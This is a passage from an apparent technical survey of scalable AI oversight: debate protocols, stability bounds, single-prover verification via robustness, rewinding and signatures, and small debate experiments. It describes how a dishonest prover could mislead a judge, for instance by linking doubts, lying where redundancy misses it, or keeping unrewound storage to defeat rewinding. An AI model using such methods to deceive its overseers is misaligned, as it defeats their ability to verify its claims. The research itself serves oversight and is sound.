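Let z* be the correct answers to the subclaims and M the rule that turns answers into a conclusion. A split is *ρ-stable* if, for every set of estimates Bob could give,

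|P(M(z) = 1) − M(z*)| ≤ ρ · (the largest |P(zᵢ = 1) − zᵢ*| over the subclaims i)

The left side is Bob's error about the conclusion, and the right side is ρ times his worst error about any subclaim.

Suppose eight of the twelve studies really do favour the drug. To overturn the majority, at least two of the eight would have to be wrong. If Bob's doubt about each study is at most 10%, he expects at most 0.8 of the eight to be wrong, so he can give a probability of at most 0.8/2, or 40%, to two or more being wrong. His error about the conclusion is at most four times his error about a study, so ρ = 4. The same holds whenever two thirds of a large set of studies favour the drug, because a quarter of those would have to be wrong. Other cases are easy to work out in the same way:

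| Evidence | Answers that must change to flip the conclusion | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Majority rule, 12 of 12 in favour | 6 of the 12 | 2 |
| Majority rule, 8 of 12 in favour | 2 of the 8 | 4 |
| Majority rule, 7 of 12 in favour | 1 of the 7 | 7 |
| All 12 subclaims must be true | 1 of the 12 | 12 |

Brown-Cohen and colleagues think it is natural to require stability in arguments that rest on fuzzy judgments. Scientists who pool many studies, for example, already check whether dropping any one of them would change the result.

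The 2025 preprint measured Bob's error on each subclaim *given the answers to the earlier ones*, which made too many arguments look stable. In the drug example, suppose Bob is off by at most 1% on each of the eight studies, whatever the answers about the others. The chance that two or more fail is then below 0.3%, so the majority was extremely stable under the old definition. But Bob can link his doubts by giving a 4% chance that exactly two of the eight studies are wrong, without saying which two. His doubt about each study alone is then only 1%, but his doubt about the conclusion is 4%.

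The old definition didn't cover this Bob, because once one study turns out to be wrong, the chance that the next is wrong jumps to at least 14%. But 96% of the time no study turns out to be wrong, so Alice sees only small errors and has nothing to challenge. The proof that debaters do best by being honest had assumed that small visible errors add up to a small error in the conclusion. The corrected definition accounts for linked doubts by using each subclaim's overall (marginal) probability.

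### Why honesty pays

The completeness theorem covers questions for which Alice knows the answer to every subclaim and all her splits are ρ-stable. If she plays honestly, her expected payoff is at least

1/ρᵈ⁺¹

whatever Bob does and however much computing power he has.

The drug debate shows why the stakes have to grow by a factor of ρ. The claim is true, but Bob starts by estimating its probability at 30%, so his error is 0.7. If he corrects himself in the first round by giving accurate estimates for the studies, he loses 0.7 × 1/64. If he instead keeps his estimates consistent with 30%, stability requires him to be off by at least 0.7/4 on some study. Alice picks that study, and the next round is worth four times as much. If he keeps this up until the human verdict, he is still off by at least 0.7/64, and errors there count at full value, so he loses at least as much as he would have by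 correcting himself in the first round. Including her opening reward, Alice gets at least 0.7/64 + 0.3/256, or about 3/256. She would have got only 1/256 if Bob had told the truth from the start, so he has no reason to lie.

### Why lying doesn't

According to the soundness theorem, for every strategy Alice might use there is a strategy for Bob that keeps her expected payoff, averaged over the questions, to at most

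P(Alice's answer is correct)/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η

where η is a margin that Bob can shrink by computing more. This doesn't require stability, or that anyone can answer the subclaims.

The proof uses *outcome indistinguishability*, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2021. For example, a forecaster might give a 30% chance of rain. A tester sees the forecast together with either the real weather or the result of a random draw that comes up "rain" 30% of the time, and tries to tell which it was. The forecasts are outcome-indistinguishable for a group of testers if none of them does noticeably better than chance. The forecasts don't have to be good, because someone who knows only the season can pass if the testers also know only the season.

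For Bob, the testers are all the tests that Alice could carry out with a little extra computation. If h(x) stands for his estimates on question x, every such test f has to satisfy

|E[f(x, z, h(x))] with the true answers z − E[f(x, z, h(x))] with z drawn from h(x)| < δ

for some small δ. If Alice could predict the direction of Bob's errors, her prediction would be a test that he fails. Estimates that pass every test therefore leave her almost nothing to gain from the splits or the human verdict. Only the opening payment is left, and she receives it about as often as her answer is correct.

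To show that such estimates exist, Brown-Cohen and colleagues start by having Bob assign equal probability to each of the 2^q combinations of true and false. Whenever one of Alice's tests exposes him, they shift his probabilities in the direction the test indicates. This is a form of online gradient descent, a standard method in learning theory, and its known rate of convergence limits the number of shifts. The resulting Bob is a fairly small program that uses Alice's program as a subroutine.

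Nobody can run this procedure, because checking whether a test exposes Bob requires the true answers. The proof shows that a good Bob exists, but training would have to find him some other way.

### The price of the guarantees

With ρ = 4 and three splits, an honest Alice is guaranteed a reward of only 1/256, on a scale where the human verdict can be worth 1. At depth 6 the guaranteed reward is 1/16,384. Training has to pick out this small signal from noisy debates.

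The margin η has to be smaller still. If Alice gives wrong answers to 1% of the questions, the theorem lowers her limit by only 1/25,600, so a larger η could hide the difference. In the proof, Bob's computation grows with 1/η², which is about 655 million at η = 1/25,600, and with 2^(3q) (2^(2q) in the 2025 preprint). For twelve subclaims, 2³⁶ is about 69 billion, so the product is roughly 4.5 × 10¹⁹ before any constants. Theorists can treat q as a constant while questions get longer, and in that sense Bob's work is comparable to Alice's. The figure is far too large for a real model, but it is only an upper limit, and a real Bob may need far less. Against the single hidden flaw among ten subclaims, he needed no computation beyond dividing his doubt by ten.

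The guarantee also depends on the order of play. It concerns a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob then finds his best response. That response may differ for each of Alice's strategies, so if she changes hers during training, Bob has to adapt. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that a developer could judge whether training has worked from Alice's average payoff, which falls below a known threshold if she doesn't give correct answers. But this test is only informative if Bob plays well, because Alice could also get a high payoff by exploiting a weak Bob's mistakes.

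In the discussion below Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Irving added that Bob has to know what Alice knows. If the two are similar, such as copies of one model, and Bob can also see Alice's reasoning or her context, she shouldn't be able to hide things from him. If Alice is a stronger or very different model, she may find arguments he can't defend against.

### A first test with trained models

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models to play the game using multiple-choice questions from the QuALITY dataset, which are about passages that are often several thousand words long. Alice and Bob both started from a one-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama, and two larger commercial models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, stood in for the human judge. Bob learned from the judge's verdicts after every batch of debates, and Alice learned by reinforcement after every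 fifth batch, for up to 100 batches.

Neither Alice nor Bob learned much. Bob's accuracy stayed around 60%, and Alice's average reward was mostly negative. Models with three and eight billion parameters did no better, although the largest took four days to train. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model, Alice's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and Bob's estimates stayed close to 50% even though he could read the passage.

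Guan and Hou's experiment shows that models as small as theirs can't yet play the game well enough to learn anything from its rewards. It doesn't establish their conclusions that there is a structural mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what gradient-based training can learn, and that scale alone doesn't explain the failure. The one-billion-parameter Alice had at most about 20 updates and hardly changed, so the experiment is little evidence of where the incentives would have led her. Guan and Hou themselves list small models and shallow debates among their limitations, and they didn't test obfuscated arguments.

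### True arguments that fail

If a true claim has no stable argument, an honest Alice may earn no more than a liar would. Suppose she splits each claim into ten subclaims, over three levels, all of which have to be true, and the developer has set ρ to 4. Bob gives the main claim a probability of 0% and spreads his doubt evenly at each level. By the time the human judges a subclaim, Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1 percentage points, so Alice earns 0.001, about a quarter of the guaranteed reward of 1/256. The developer could admit her argument by setting ρ to 10, but the guaranteed reward would fall to 1/10,000.

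This makes the protocol less useful without making it less safe, since a liar still gains nothing. But for Barnes, whose experiments revealed the problem, the difficulty was always usefulness, because it's easy to be safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. She wanted a way to tell honest arguments from obfuscated ones that look the same. In her comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, she praised the technical work. But she said, and Irving agreed, that it didn't solve her original examples and shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether obfuscation is a problem.

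Barnes also objected that the definition of stability ruled out any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be correct. The corrected definition lets errors grow by a factor of ρ at each level, so a claim that needs four true subclaims now passes with ρ = 4. But for arguments of this kind ρ always equals the number of subclaims, so the debate saves no work compared with checking every subclaim. Three levels of splitting into four produce only 64 final subclaims, which a person could read.

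In 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed making fragile arguments stable by replacing each human judgment with the majority verdict of several independent pieces of evidence. This doesn't work against linked doubts. Suppose each of ten necessary steps has five pieces of evidence behind it. Bob can say that three of the five pieces are bad in one of the ten steps, but that he doesn't know which step. He then gives each piece only a 6% chance of being bad, yet he is certain that the conclusion is false. Voting therefore raises ρ from 10 to nearly 17. The proposal also needed someone to establish that the evidence was independent, which the protocol doesn't check. If it wasn't, even the safety guarantee could fail.

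A different problem arises if human judges are consistently biased. One commenter imagined judges who think positive-sounding claims are probably true and negative-sounding ones probably false. Alice writes the subclaims, so she can word them to bring out contradictions in the judges' views. Bob then loses whether he predicts the judges or stays consistent. Irving replied that this bias would spoil the answer even if people checked every branch of the argument, so the problem isn't specific to debate. He still thought it was a big issue, especially for judging AI research on safety, because people love to be optimistic about new safety schemes.

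### A simpler protocol with stronger guarantees

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, found that ρ-stability is equivalent to a bound on *fractional block sensitivity*, a quantity that theorists already used to study how many questions a verifier must ask. This led them, with Brown-Cohen as a co-author, to a debate without probabilities or growing stakes:

1. Alice splits the claim into subclaims and says which are true.
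2. Bob checks how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in her answers. If the split isn't ρ-stable, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise Bob picks one subclaim at random, giving more weight to those on which the conclusion depends more, and they repeat the process with that subclaim.
4. After d splits, a human judges the last subclaim. Alice wins if her answer matches the verdict.

In the drug example, Alice says that eight of the twelve studies favour the drug, and Bob picks one of the eight at random. If the drug claim is false, at least two of the eight must be wrong, so he has at least a 1/4 chance of picking a wrong one. Over three splits, his chance of catching a false answer is at least (1/4)³, or 1 in 64. An honest Alice with a stable argument never loses, so the developer can run 300 debates and reject her answer if she loses any of them. A false answer has less than a 1% chance of surviving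 all 300.

The number of debates depends on ρ and d, not on the number of subclaims. With 90 studies per split, 60 of them in favour, 300 debates are still enough, although the full argument has 729,000 final subclaims. Prover-estimator debate needs up to 300 human judgments, while doubly-efficient debate needed one. But in doubly-efficient debate Bob had to check the whole argument, and here he only needs to see how the conclusion depends on the studies, without knowing whether any of them are sound.

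The new protocol handles the same class of problems as prover-estimator debate but has stronger guarantees. They hold for every question, whereas the older protocol was sound only on average over many questions. Honest play is also a *dominant strategy*, meaning it is best for each debater whatever the other does. Bob therefore doesn't have to adapt to a particular Alice, which should make training more stable, though Li and colleagues report no experiments.

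Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if people's judgments are a black box. If every split in an argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ and all the final questions are different, Bob and the judge together need at least (1 − 2ε)ρᵈ human judgments to reach the right verdict with probability 1 − ε, even if they can read the whole argument. For ρ = 4, three splits (d = 3) and a 1% error rate, that is 63 judgments. An argument that needs all of its thousand steps to be correct therefore requires nearly a thousand judgments under any protocol. Chen and colleagues can do without the second debater under a related condition, that the result survives a small share of wrong human answers.

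## Checking human-judged work with a single prover

The theory of debate assumes that one powerful model will expose another's false claims to the judge. If both models mislead the judge, the theory's guarantees no longer apply. But Guan and colleagues point out that overseers need help most when they don't know whether they can trust any model. Three papers from 2026 therefore return to a single prover, which may be dishonest in any way.

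No single-prover method works efficiently for every computation that consults an oracle, so each paper adds an assumption. In July, Chen and colleagues assumed either that the result holds even if a small share of the oracle's answers are wrong, or that the oracle is a polynomial. In October, Guan and colleagues also assumed that the result tolerates wrong answers, and they let the verifier restore the model to an earlier state. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, also from October, assumes that the oracle signs its answers.

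All three papers concern a program that the verifier knows but doesn't have the resources to run. They don't cover tasks that nobody can write a program for, which Chen and colleagues list as an open problem.

### Separating the judgments from the program

Suppose a program asks a doctor 100,000 questions about patient records, such as whether a scan shows a stroke. It then fits a statistical model to her answers and reports whether a drug is dangerous. A prover could try to convince a verifier of the result like this:

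1. The prover lists the doctor's 100,000 answers.
2. It proves that the program, given this list, reaches the claimed result.
3. The verifier picks a few entries at random and puts those questions to the doctor.

Step 2 is only ordinary computation on the list of answers, so the algebraic methods that fail for human judgment work on it.

Step 3 is useful only if a false result requires many false answers. Chen and colleagues call a computation *ε-robust* if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. If ε is 5%, a prover with a false result needs more than 5,000 false answers on its list, and 90 random questions miss all of them less than 1% of the time. For a list of a billion answers, 90 questions would still be enough.

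But the verifier can't read the whole list. If it asks the prover for entry 512, the prover can give the doctor's true answer but use a different one in step 2. Most of the machinery in the protocols for robust computations is there to prevent this.

### Proofs of proximity and checksums

Chen and colleagues start with programs whose questions don't depend on earlier answers. The prover and verifier run an *interactive proof of proximity*, in which the verifier reads only a few entries of a long input. The guarantee is weaker than usual, since the verifier only has to reject inputs that are far from every acceptable one. Robustness provides this distance, because more than a fraction ε of the doctor's true answers would have to change to produce a false result.

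The prover supplies each entry the verifier wants to read, along with the question it answers. The verifier checks these answers with the doctor. The prover then gives a doubly-efficient proof that the program asks those questions.

If later questions depend on earlier answers, the verifier needs those answers to tell whether a question is the right one. Chen and colleagues sort the questions into levels, so that each depends only on answers at lower levels. The prover and verifier then work down from the top level, using one proof of proximity for each level. But each proof shows only that *some* list of answers close to the true one leads to the questions above it. Several lists may be close enough, and the prover could switch between them from one proof to the next.

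To prevent this, the prover has to send a *checksum* of its list for each level at the start, a short summary that no two different lists close to the truth can share. For example, if at most one entry can be wrong, two numbers are enough: the count of yes answers and the sum of their positions. If entries 2, 5 and 9 are yes, the checksum is (3, 16). Two different lists that each have at most one wrong entry differ in at most two places. Either their counts differ, or one yes has moved and their sums differ.

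Chen and colleagues use Reed–Solomon codes, a standard kind of error-correcting code, to get the same effect for any number of wrong entries. This takes about two numbers per wrong entry. In every proof of proximity, the prover must also show that its list matches the checksum.

For a program with ℓ questions in d levels, a circuit of depth D and an input of length n, the verifier asks the doctor about d/ε questions. Leaving out logarithmic factors and the cost of lowering the error, its computing time is

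d · (εℓD + 1/ε + n)

and the protocol is sound against provers with unlimited computing power. The first term can be large. With a million questions and ε = 5%, εℓ is 50,000, and the verifier has to multiply that by the depth. It may use a smaller ε than the task allows, which saves computing time but takes more of the doctor's. At ε = 0.1%, εℓ falls to 1,000, while 1/ε rises from 20 to 1,000.

Chen and colleagues also have a version that uses cryptography to reduce the verifier's work. The prover hashes the entries of its list, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one short value is left. It sends this value before it learns which entries the verifier will check. To show a different entry later, it would have to find a *collision*, meaning two inputs with the same hash. The verifier asks 2/ε questions, or 40 if ε is 5%, and its work no longer depends on the size of the program,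 apart from logarithmic factors. However, the protocol is sound only against provers that can't find collisions.

### Oracles that are polynomials

A program doesn't need to be robust if the oracle's answers are the values of a low-degree polynomial O. The prover fits a polynomial G through the program's questions and a polynomial F through the answers, so that F(X) = O(G(X)). It commits to both cryptographically and proves that the program reaches the claimed result with these questions and answers. The verifier then picks a random point u, gets G(u) and F(u) from the prover, and asks the oracle a single question, G(u), to check that the answer is F(u).

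For example, suppose the oracle squares its input, with arithmetic that wraps around at 101, and the program queries the oracle on 3 and then 5. An honest prover uses G(X) = 2X + 1 and F(X) = (2X + 1)². To change the second answer from 25 to 26, a dishonest prover needs a different F, such as 17X − 8, which gives 9 and 26. If the verifier picks u = 10, it queries the oracle on 21. The oracle returns 37, but the false polynomial gives 61, so the verifier rejects. The two polynomials agree at only two of the 101 points.

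Unfortunately, the program never asks about 21, and a person has no answer to such a question, just as the reviewer could not judge case file (5, 20, 7). Chen and colleagues suggest using the low-degree extension of a database such as the web. But computing one value of the extension generally requires going through the whole database, and someone the verifier trusts has to do it.

### Rewinding the model

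An AI developer controls the machine that the prover runs on, and so can rewind the prover between questions. Guan and colleagues call a protocol that uses this power a *rewindable interactive proof*. For a robust program, theirs works as follows:

1. The verifier reads the program once and stores a summary of it, which it can use for every input.
2. The prover runs the program on the input at hand. It records every oracle answer and intermediate result, and encodes the record with an error-correcting code. It keeps the encoded record to itself.
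3. The prover gives an interactive oracle proof that the record follows the program and ends with the claimed output. Whenever the verifier wants to read a symbol of one of the prover's strings, it restores the prover to the moment when it had just fixed that string, and then asks for the symbol.
4. The verifier picks about 1.8/ε of the program's oracle questions at random. With the prover's help, it recovers these questions and their recorded answers from the encoding.
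5. It puts the same questions to the oracle, and accepts if the answers match and every other check succeeded.

A restored prover doesn't know what else the verifier has asked, so its possible replies form one fixed string, like those of separated provers.

With separated provers, the verifier may need thousands of repetitions to catch a prover whose replies don't match the string. Rewinding removes this need because every reply comes from the string, so the chance of error is exactly that of the interactive oracle proof.

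A prover with a false output can get it accepted in three ways. The proof may fail to detect an invalid record, the recovered entries may be wrong, or the random questions may miss all the false answers. Guan and colleagues show that these have probabilities of at most 1/12, 1/12 and 1/6, for a total of at most 1/3. Repeating the protocol 26 times brings the total below one in a trillion. These bounds hold even if the prover has unlimited computing power.

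Ignoring logarithmic factors, the verifier takes time n + m + 1/ε for an input of length n and an output of length m, regardless of how long the program runs. The honest prover takes time proportional to the size of the program. Chen and colleagues showed only that their honest provers run in polynomial time, which could be far slower.

The guarantee fails if the model has any storage that the verifier doesn't rewind. For example, if the model can write to a file on another machine, it can note which symbol the verifier requested. After the verifier restores the model's saved state, the model can read the note and choose a reply that fits the earlier one, even though no single record contains both. A cache, a tool that keeps a log, or a web page that the model can edit would create the same problem. The saved state also has to include the source of the model's random choices.

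A model that normally uses tools and the internet would therefore have to work without them while the verifier questions it. This may be inconvenient, but engineers can inspect a machine's connections more easily than they can establish that a debater is honest.

### The cost in practice

Guan and colleagues implemented their protocol using a weak image classifier, the judge in the first debate experiment, as the oracle. The classifier sees six pixels of a handwritten digit and guesses which digit it is. It is right for 59.4% of random six-pixel views. The program asks it about many views of one image and outputs whether it guesses a given digit for a majority of them.

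They ran this on 50 images with between 2⁸ and 2²⁶ views each (a few images didn't have enough distinct views for the two largest sizes). The chance of accepting a false output was below one in a trillion. These are the median results, with times as multiples of the time it takes to run the program directly:

| Views in the program | Views the verifier checks | Verifier's time | Prover's time |
|---|---|---|---|
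| 256 | 76 | 6,976 | 4,809 |
| 65,536 | 76 | 46 | 117 |
| 1,048,576 | 76 | 4.0 | 65 |
| 16,777,216 | 78 | 0.39 | 59 |
| 67,108,864 | 80 | 0.12 | 59 |

The verifier needs about 76 oracle answers at every size, because the programs are all about equally robust, with a median ε between 0.30 and 0.32. Running the verifier becomes faster than running the program at about seven million views. The prover takes about 60 times as long as the program at the larger sizes.

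The protocol would compare better on time if the oracle were slower. Both sides looked up the classifier's answers in a table, so running the largest program took only 16 milliseconds. If a person took two minutes per answer, 67 million answers would take over two million hours, while 80 answers would take less than three hours.

But this experiment doesn't show that the verifier needs a prover. Guan and colleagues concede that, for a majority vote, the verifier could estimate the result by sampling about as many views itself. The protocol is meant for programs that process the answers further or use them to choose later questions, and the experiment didn't include one. The researchers also selected images for which the smallest program was at least 1/8-robust, and calculated ε from all the answers, which a real verifier wouldn't have.

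The prover in the experiment could look up every answer too, but it would have to predict human judgments. A model that predicts people correctly 99% of the time would get 76 answers in a row right less than half the time, so the verifier would often reject a true result. The verifier could instead allow a few mismatches between the prover's answers and the human judgments. Suppose 1% of the answers are mismatches when the result is true, and more than 5% must be when it is false. A verifier that asks 500 questions and allows up to 13 mismatches will be wrong less than 1% of the time in either case.

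Guan and colleagues' second experiment compares rewinding with cryptography on a task without an oracle. The experiment starts from Flock, a state-of-the-art system for proving that someone has computed a large batch of hashes correctly. Flock uses hashing to keep the strings of an interactive oracle proof fixed. They used rewinding for this instead, and their prover was 1.8 to 2.1 times faster. On the largest batch it took 10.6 seconds, compared with Flock's 19.8.

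Some of this gain comes from a lower security setting. Flock produces a proof that anyone can check later, so a cheating prover can keep trying in private until a false proof passes. A prover that has to answer a live verifier gets only one attempt, so a lower setting is enough. A live prover that used hashing could also use the lower setting, so rewinding accounts for only part of the speedup. The measurements also leave out the time needed to save and restore the prover, although the verifier does this before every request and a large model's state takes time to copy.

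### When one wrong judgment decides the matter

Chen and colleagues think that robustness is a natural assumption when people supply the answers, because people make mistakes. They leave open which realistic oversight tasks are robust. Some cases can be worked out from the definition:

| Task | Rule | Wrong answers that can change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Contract with 30,000 answers, one unfavourable | All must be favourable | 1 |
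| Proof with 1,000 steps, one false | All must be true | 1 |
| Diagnosis by 20 questions, each chosen from the last answer | Follow the answers | 1 |
| 12 studies, 8 in favour | More than half | 2 |
| Survey with 30,000 replies, 50.1% in favour | More than half | 30 |
| Survey with 30,000 replies, 60% in favour | More than half | 3,000 |

In the diagnosis, a wrong first answer can lead to 19 questions that the program should never have asked. The doctor may answer all 19 correctly, so only the first answer counts as wrong.

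Only the survey with a clear majority is both large and robust enough for a few dozen spot checks. Even the examples that introduce the two papers may fail this test. Chen and colleagues begin with a legal contract in which every passage must be correct, so one bad passage makes the whole contract incorrect. Guan and colleagues describe a model that reads hundreds of pages of a company's records to determine which laws the company has broken, and the answer could depend on a single email. Whether a program contains a hidden backdoor may depend on one line. Doubly-efficient debate can settle such questions with one human answer, because the opponent points to the passage, the email or the line.

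Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust, for example by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. This protects against honest mistakes, but not against a prover that chooses where to lie. With one opinion on each of the contract's 30,000 questions, the prover has to misreport one answer in 30,000. With five opinions on each, it has to misreport three in 150,000, a smaller share, so a random check is even less likely to find a lie. To help against such a prover, redundancy would have to spread each judgment across the whole list, as an error-correcting code does, and people can't answer encoded questions. Chen and colleagues list turning the idea into a theoretical model as future work.

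The verifier also has to know how robust the result is. Chen and colleagues require the program to be robust on every input, which rules out a simple majority vote if some inputs produce a near tie. Guan and colleagues require robustness only on the input at hand, but their protocol does not detect when the verifier has chosen too large an ε. Suppose the verifier sets ε to 5% and asks 36 questions, but changing 0.6% of the answers is enough to change the result. A prover that misreports only those answers will pass the spot checks about 80% of the time.

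The protocols for robust computations therefore suit tasks where many judgments each carry a little weight and the result isn't close. Examples might include calculating a model's average score over thousands of graded answers or establishing a statistical finding with a large effect.

### Signed answers

Signatures work even if the result depends on a single answer. A digital signature is a short string that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone with the matching public key can check. If the doctor signs each of her answers together with the question, a prover can't invent or change an answer, because it can't produce her signature.

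The prover puts all its questions to the doctor and collects the signed answers. It then proves that it has a list of signed answers on which every signature is valid and the program reaches the claimed result. This is an ordinary NP claim, which a computer could check without consulting anyone, so a standard cryptographic proof is enough. The verifier needs only the doctor's public key and does much less work than the program. It does not need an honest opponent or a robust result.

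However, the method doesn't reduce the number of questions somebody has to answer. A prover in a debate can predict what the lawyer would say about a contract, but it can't predict her signature, so she would have to spend 1,000 hours judging and signing all 30,000 answers. That rules the method out for most training on human judgments. It makes more sense if the oracle is a laboratory instrument or a database, or if many people need to check the same result.

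The verifier also has to trust the signer to sign only genuine answers and to keep the key secret, because a prover that stole the key could support any claim. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* suggests using trusted hardware to sign a database's answers.

### Keeping the evidence secret

The signatures are mainly for privacy. An employer may need to know whether an employee is fit to work at heights, but has no right to see their medical records. A drug company may want to prove that it has a molecule with certain properties without revealing the molecule's structure. A proof is *zero-knowledge* if the verifier learns nothing from it except that the claim is true. Cryptographers have known since the 1980s how to give such proofs for ordinary NP claims, under standard assumptions.

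When the claim depends on an oracle, this is impossible in general, even if the verifier can do at least as much work as the program. To see why, suppose a table has a row for every possible molecule and a column for each of m laboratory tests. A coin toss decides whether each entry is 0, meaning the molecule passes the test, or 1, meaning it fails. The company claims that some row contains only zeros, but keeps secret which one. With 100 tests, a given row is all zeros with probability 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, so nobody can find such a row by trying molecules.

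Now suppose there is a protocol that is complete and sound:

1. Take a table with no row of zeros, so that the claim is false. About 37% of random tables are like this.
2. A cheating prover picks a molecule at random and runs the honest prover's program. Whenever the program asks about that molecule, the cheating prover tells it that the molecule passed the test.
3. The program sends the same messages as it would if the molecule really had passed every test. In that case the claim would be true, and the verifier would have to accept.
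4. The verifier must therefore accept with one table and reject with the other, although the prover's messages are the same. The tables differ only in one row, so the verifier has to ask the laboratory about that row.
5. To ask about it, the verifier has to know which molecule it is. So when the claim is true, an honest prover ends up revealing the secret.

The proof also covers weaker forms of privacy, in which the verifier may learn something about the molecule as long as it can't work out the whole structure. But the proof assumes that the test results are independent and random. Real molecules with similar structures often behave alike, so a protocol for a particular kind of test might still exist.

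Debate can't keep the evidence secret either, though an honest opponent can save the judge from asking a million questions. If both debaters know the secret, the dishonest one can tell the judge. If only Alice knows it, we can treat Bob and the judge together as a single verifier. A private debate would then be a private proof with one prover, which we ruled out above.

If the laboratory signs its answers, the verifier no longer has to ask it anything. The prover gives a zero-knowledge proof that it holds a molecule and a set of validly signed results on which the program accepts. The laboratory still sees the molecule, so the company has to trust it to keep the molecule secret.

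### What the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changes

Some of these protocols are sound against every prover, and others only against provers that can't solve certain problems:

| Protocol | What it assumes | Who asks the oracle, and how much | Sound against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checksums | Robust result | Verifier, about d/ε questions | Any prover |
| Hashed list | Robust result, collisions hard to find | Verifier, 2/ε | Provers with limited computing power |
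| Polynomial oracle | Low-degree oracle, SIS hard | Verifier, 1 | Provers with limited computing power |
| Rewinding | Robust result, complete rewinding | Verifier, about 1.8/ε | Any prover that the verifier can rewind |
| Signed answers | Trusted signer, collisions hard to find | Prover, every question | Provers with limited computing power |

The table leaves out the questions that the honest prover asks or predicts in the first four protocols. In SIS, the short integer solution problem, one is given some vectors and must find small integers, not all zero, such that the vectors multiplied by these integers add up to zero modulo a fixed number.

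Nobody has proved that finding collisions or solving SIS is hard, and in October 2026 a related belief turned out to be false. The *Exponential Time Hypothesis* concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment satisfies a list of three-variable clauses. According to the hypothesis, every algorithm for n variables needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps in the worst case, for some fixed c greater than 0. AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it by finding algorithms that take 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ steps, where the exponent grows more slowly than n. Lean has checked OpenAI's proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

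Refuting the hypothesis leaves every guarantee against provers with unlimited computing power intact. IP = PSPACE, MIP = NEXP, the PCP theorem, and the checksum and rewinding protocols don't depend on any problem being hard. The impossibility theorems for oracles also still hold, because they are proved by counting questions to the oracle. A refutation also doesn't settle whether P equals NP. An algorithm with 2^√n steps would refute the hypothesis, but for 10,000 variables it would still need 2¹⁰⁰ steps. The proofs that verifying neural networks is NP-hard therefore still hold, but any result that assumed the hypothesis to show that a problem takes exponential time loses its support.

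The refutation also doesn't by itself make honest proving computationally easy. In the sum-check protocol, the prover has to add up values over all assignments, which can be harder than finding out whether any of them is a solution.

The effect on the cryptographic protocols is less clear. One can write the search for a hash collision as a 3-SAT problem, so a faster algorithm for 3-SAT could also be a faster attack. But the formula for a standard hash function has tens of thousands of variables, and a simple search for a collision in a 256-bit hash takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. With that many variables, an algorithm that takes 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ steps may well be slower than the simple search. The theorems behind the hashed list and the signed answers only require that no polynomial-time attack exists, and the refutation doesn't provide one. But developers choose key lengths by estimating how long the best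 attack would take, and they now have less reason to trust those estimates.

On 28 October, Akshima, Bacho and colleagues used the refutation to give a subexponential algorithm for the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem. Many of today's digital signatures rely on the difficulty of this problem. The signed-answer protocol doesn't need elliptic curves, because hash functions are enough to build signatures. But a laboratory that signed its results with a common elliptic-curve scheme would be relying on this problem being hard.

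Guan and colleagues cite both results when they question whether it is prudent to base scalable oversight on cryptographic assumptions. Their own protocol avoids such assumptions, but only if the developer can be sure of having rewound everything the model could use as memory.

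## Experiments with trained provers and verifiers

A soundness proof limits how often any prover can convince a verifier of a false claim, provided the verifier follows its instructions exactly. It doesn't show that training will produce a prover able to make an honest case, or that a neural network can learn to be a sound verifier. Researchers have been testing both since 2018, mostly on small problems.

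### Debates about handwritten digits

Irving and colleagues ran the first experiment on debate to test their central claim, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. The language models of 2018 couldn't hold a debate, so the experiment used images of handwritten digits. The judge, a small image classifier that Guan and colleagues later used in their rewinding experiment, saw only four or six bright pixels of each digit.

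In the debate, both players see the whole image:

1. The honest player names the true digit, and the liar names another.
2. They take turns revealing one bright pixel each. They can choose which pixels to show but can't fake them.
3. The judge picks whichever of the two digits fits the revealed pixels better.

The liar could try all nine wrong digits on each image, and it won if any of them fooled the judge. The honest player still won on 88.9% of the images when the judge saw six pixels.

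| Pixels shown | Judge alone, random pixels | Debate, liar doesn't commit to a digit | Debate, liar commits to a digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Much of the gain depends on making the liar commit to a digit. Otherwise it can steer the judge towards whichever wrong answer the pixels favour. This matches the theory, in which Alice loses if she changes her answer from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through.

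In this experiment, a search program chose the moves of untrained debaters by trying out 10,000 continuations per move, with full access to the judge. The debaters therefore came close to the perfect play that the theorem assumes, and the results are evidence about the rules and the judge but not about training. The successful lies were mostly of a few kinds, such as passing off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. An honest player could have refuted a false 8 by showing a dark pixel where an 8 would be bright, but the rules allowed players to show only bright pixels.

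The debaters' advantage over the judge was also greater knowledge, not better reasoning. A pixel is a plain fact, so the debaters could not hide a flaw in a long argument, whereas those in the physics debates could.

Irving and colleagues also built a website where people could play a similar game with photos of cats and dogs. Each debater can reveal one pixel and otherwise argues in words. Alice might claim that the centre of a small rectangle is a cat's green eye. If Bob replies that it's a blade of grass, she can point out that grass would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. The honest player usually won, but the games were informal.

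### Learning to convince a fixed verifier

Training only the prover and keeping the verifier fixed preserves the soundness theorem. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) does this with a hand-written verifier that had been proved sound. A cheating model can't make this verifier accept a wrong answer, however the model was trained, so the experiment tests completeness, or how often a trained model can prove the answers it gets right.

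The task was to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000. For 212 and 159 it is 53. The model proves this by giving two whole numbers, here 1 and −1, for which

1 × 212 + (−1) × 159 = 53

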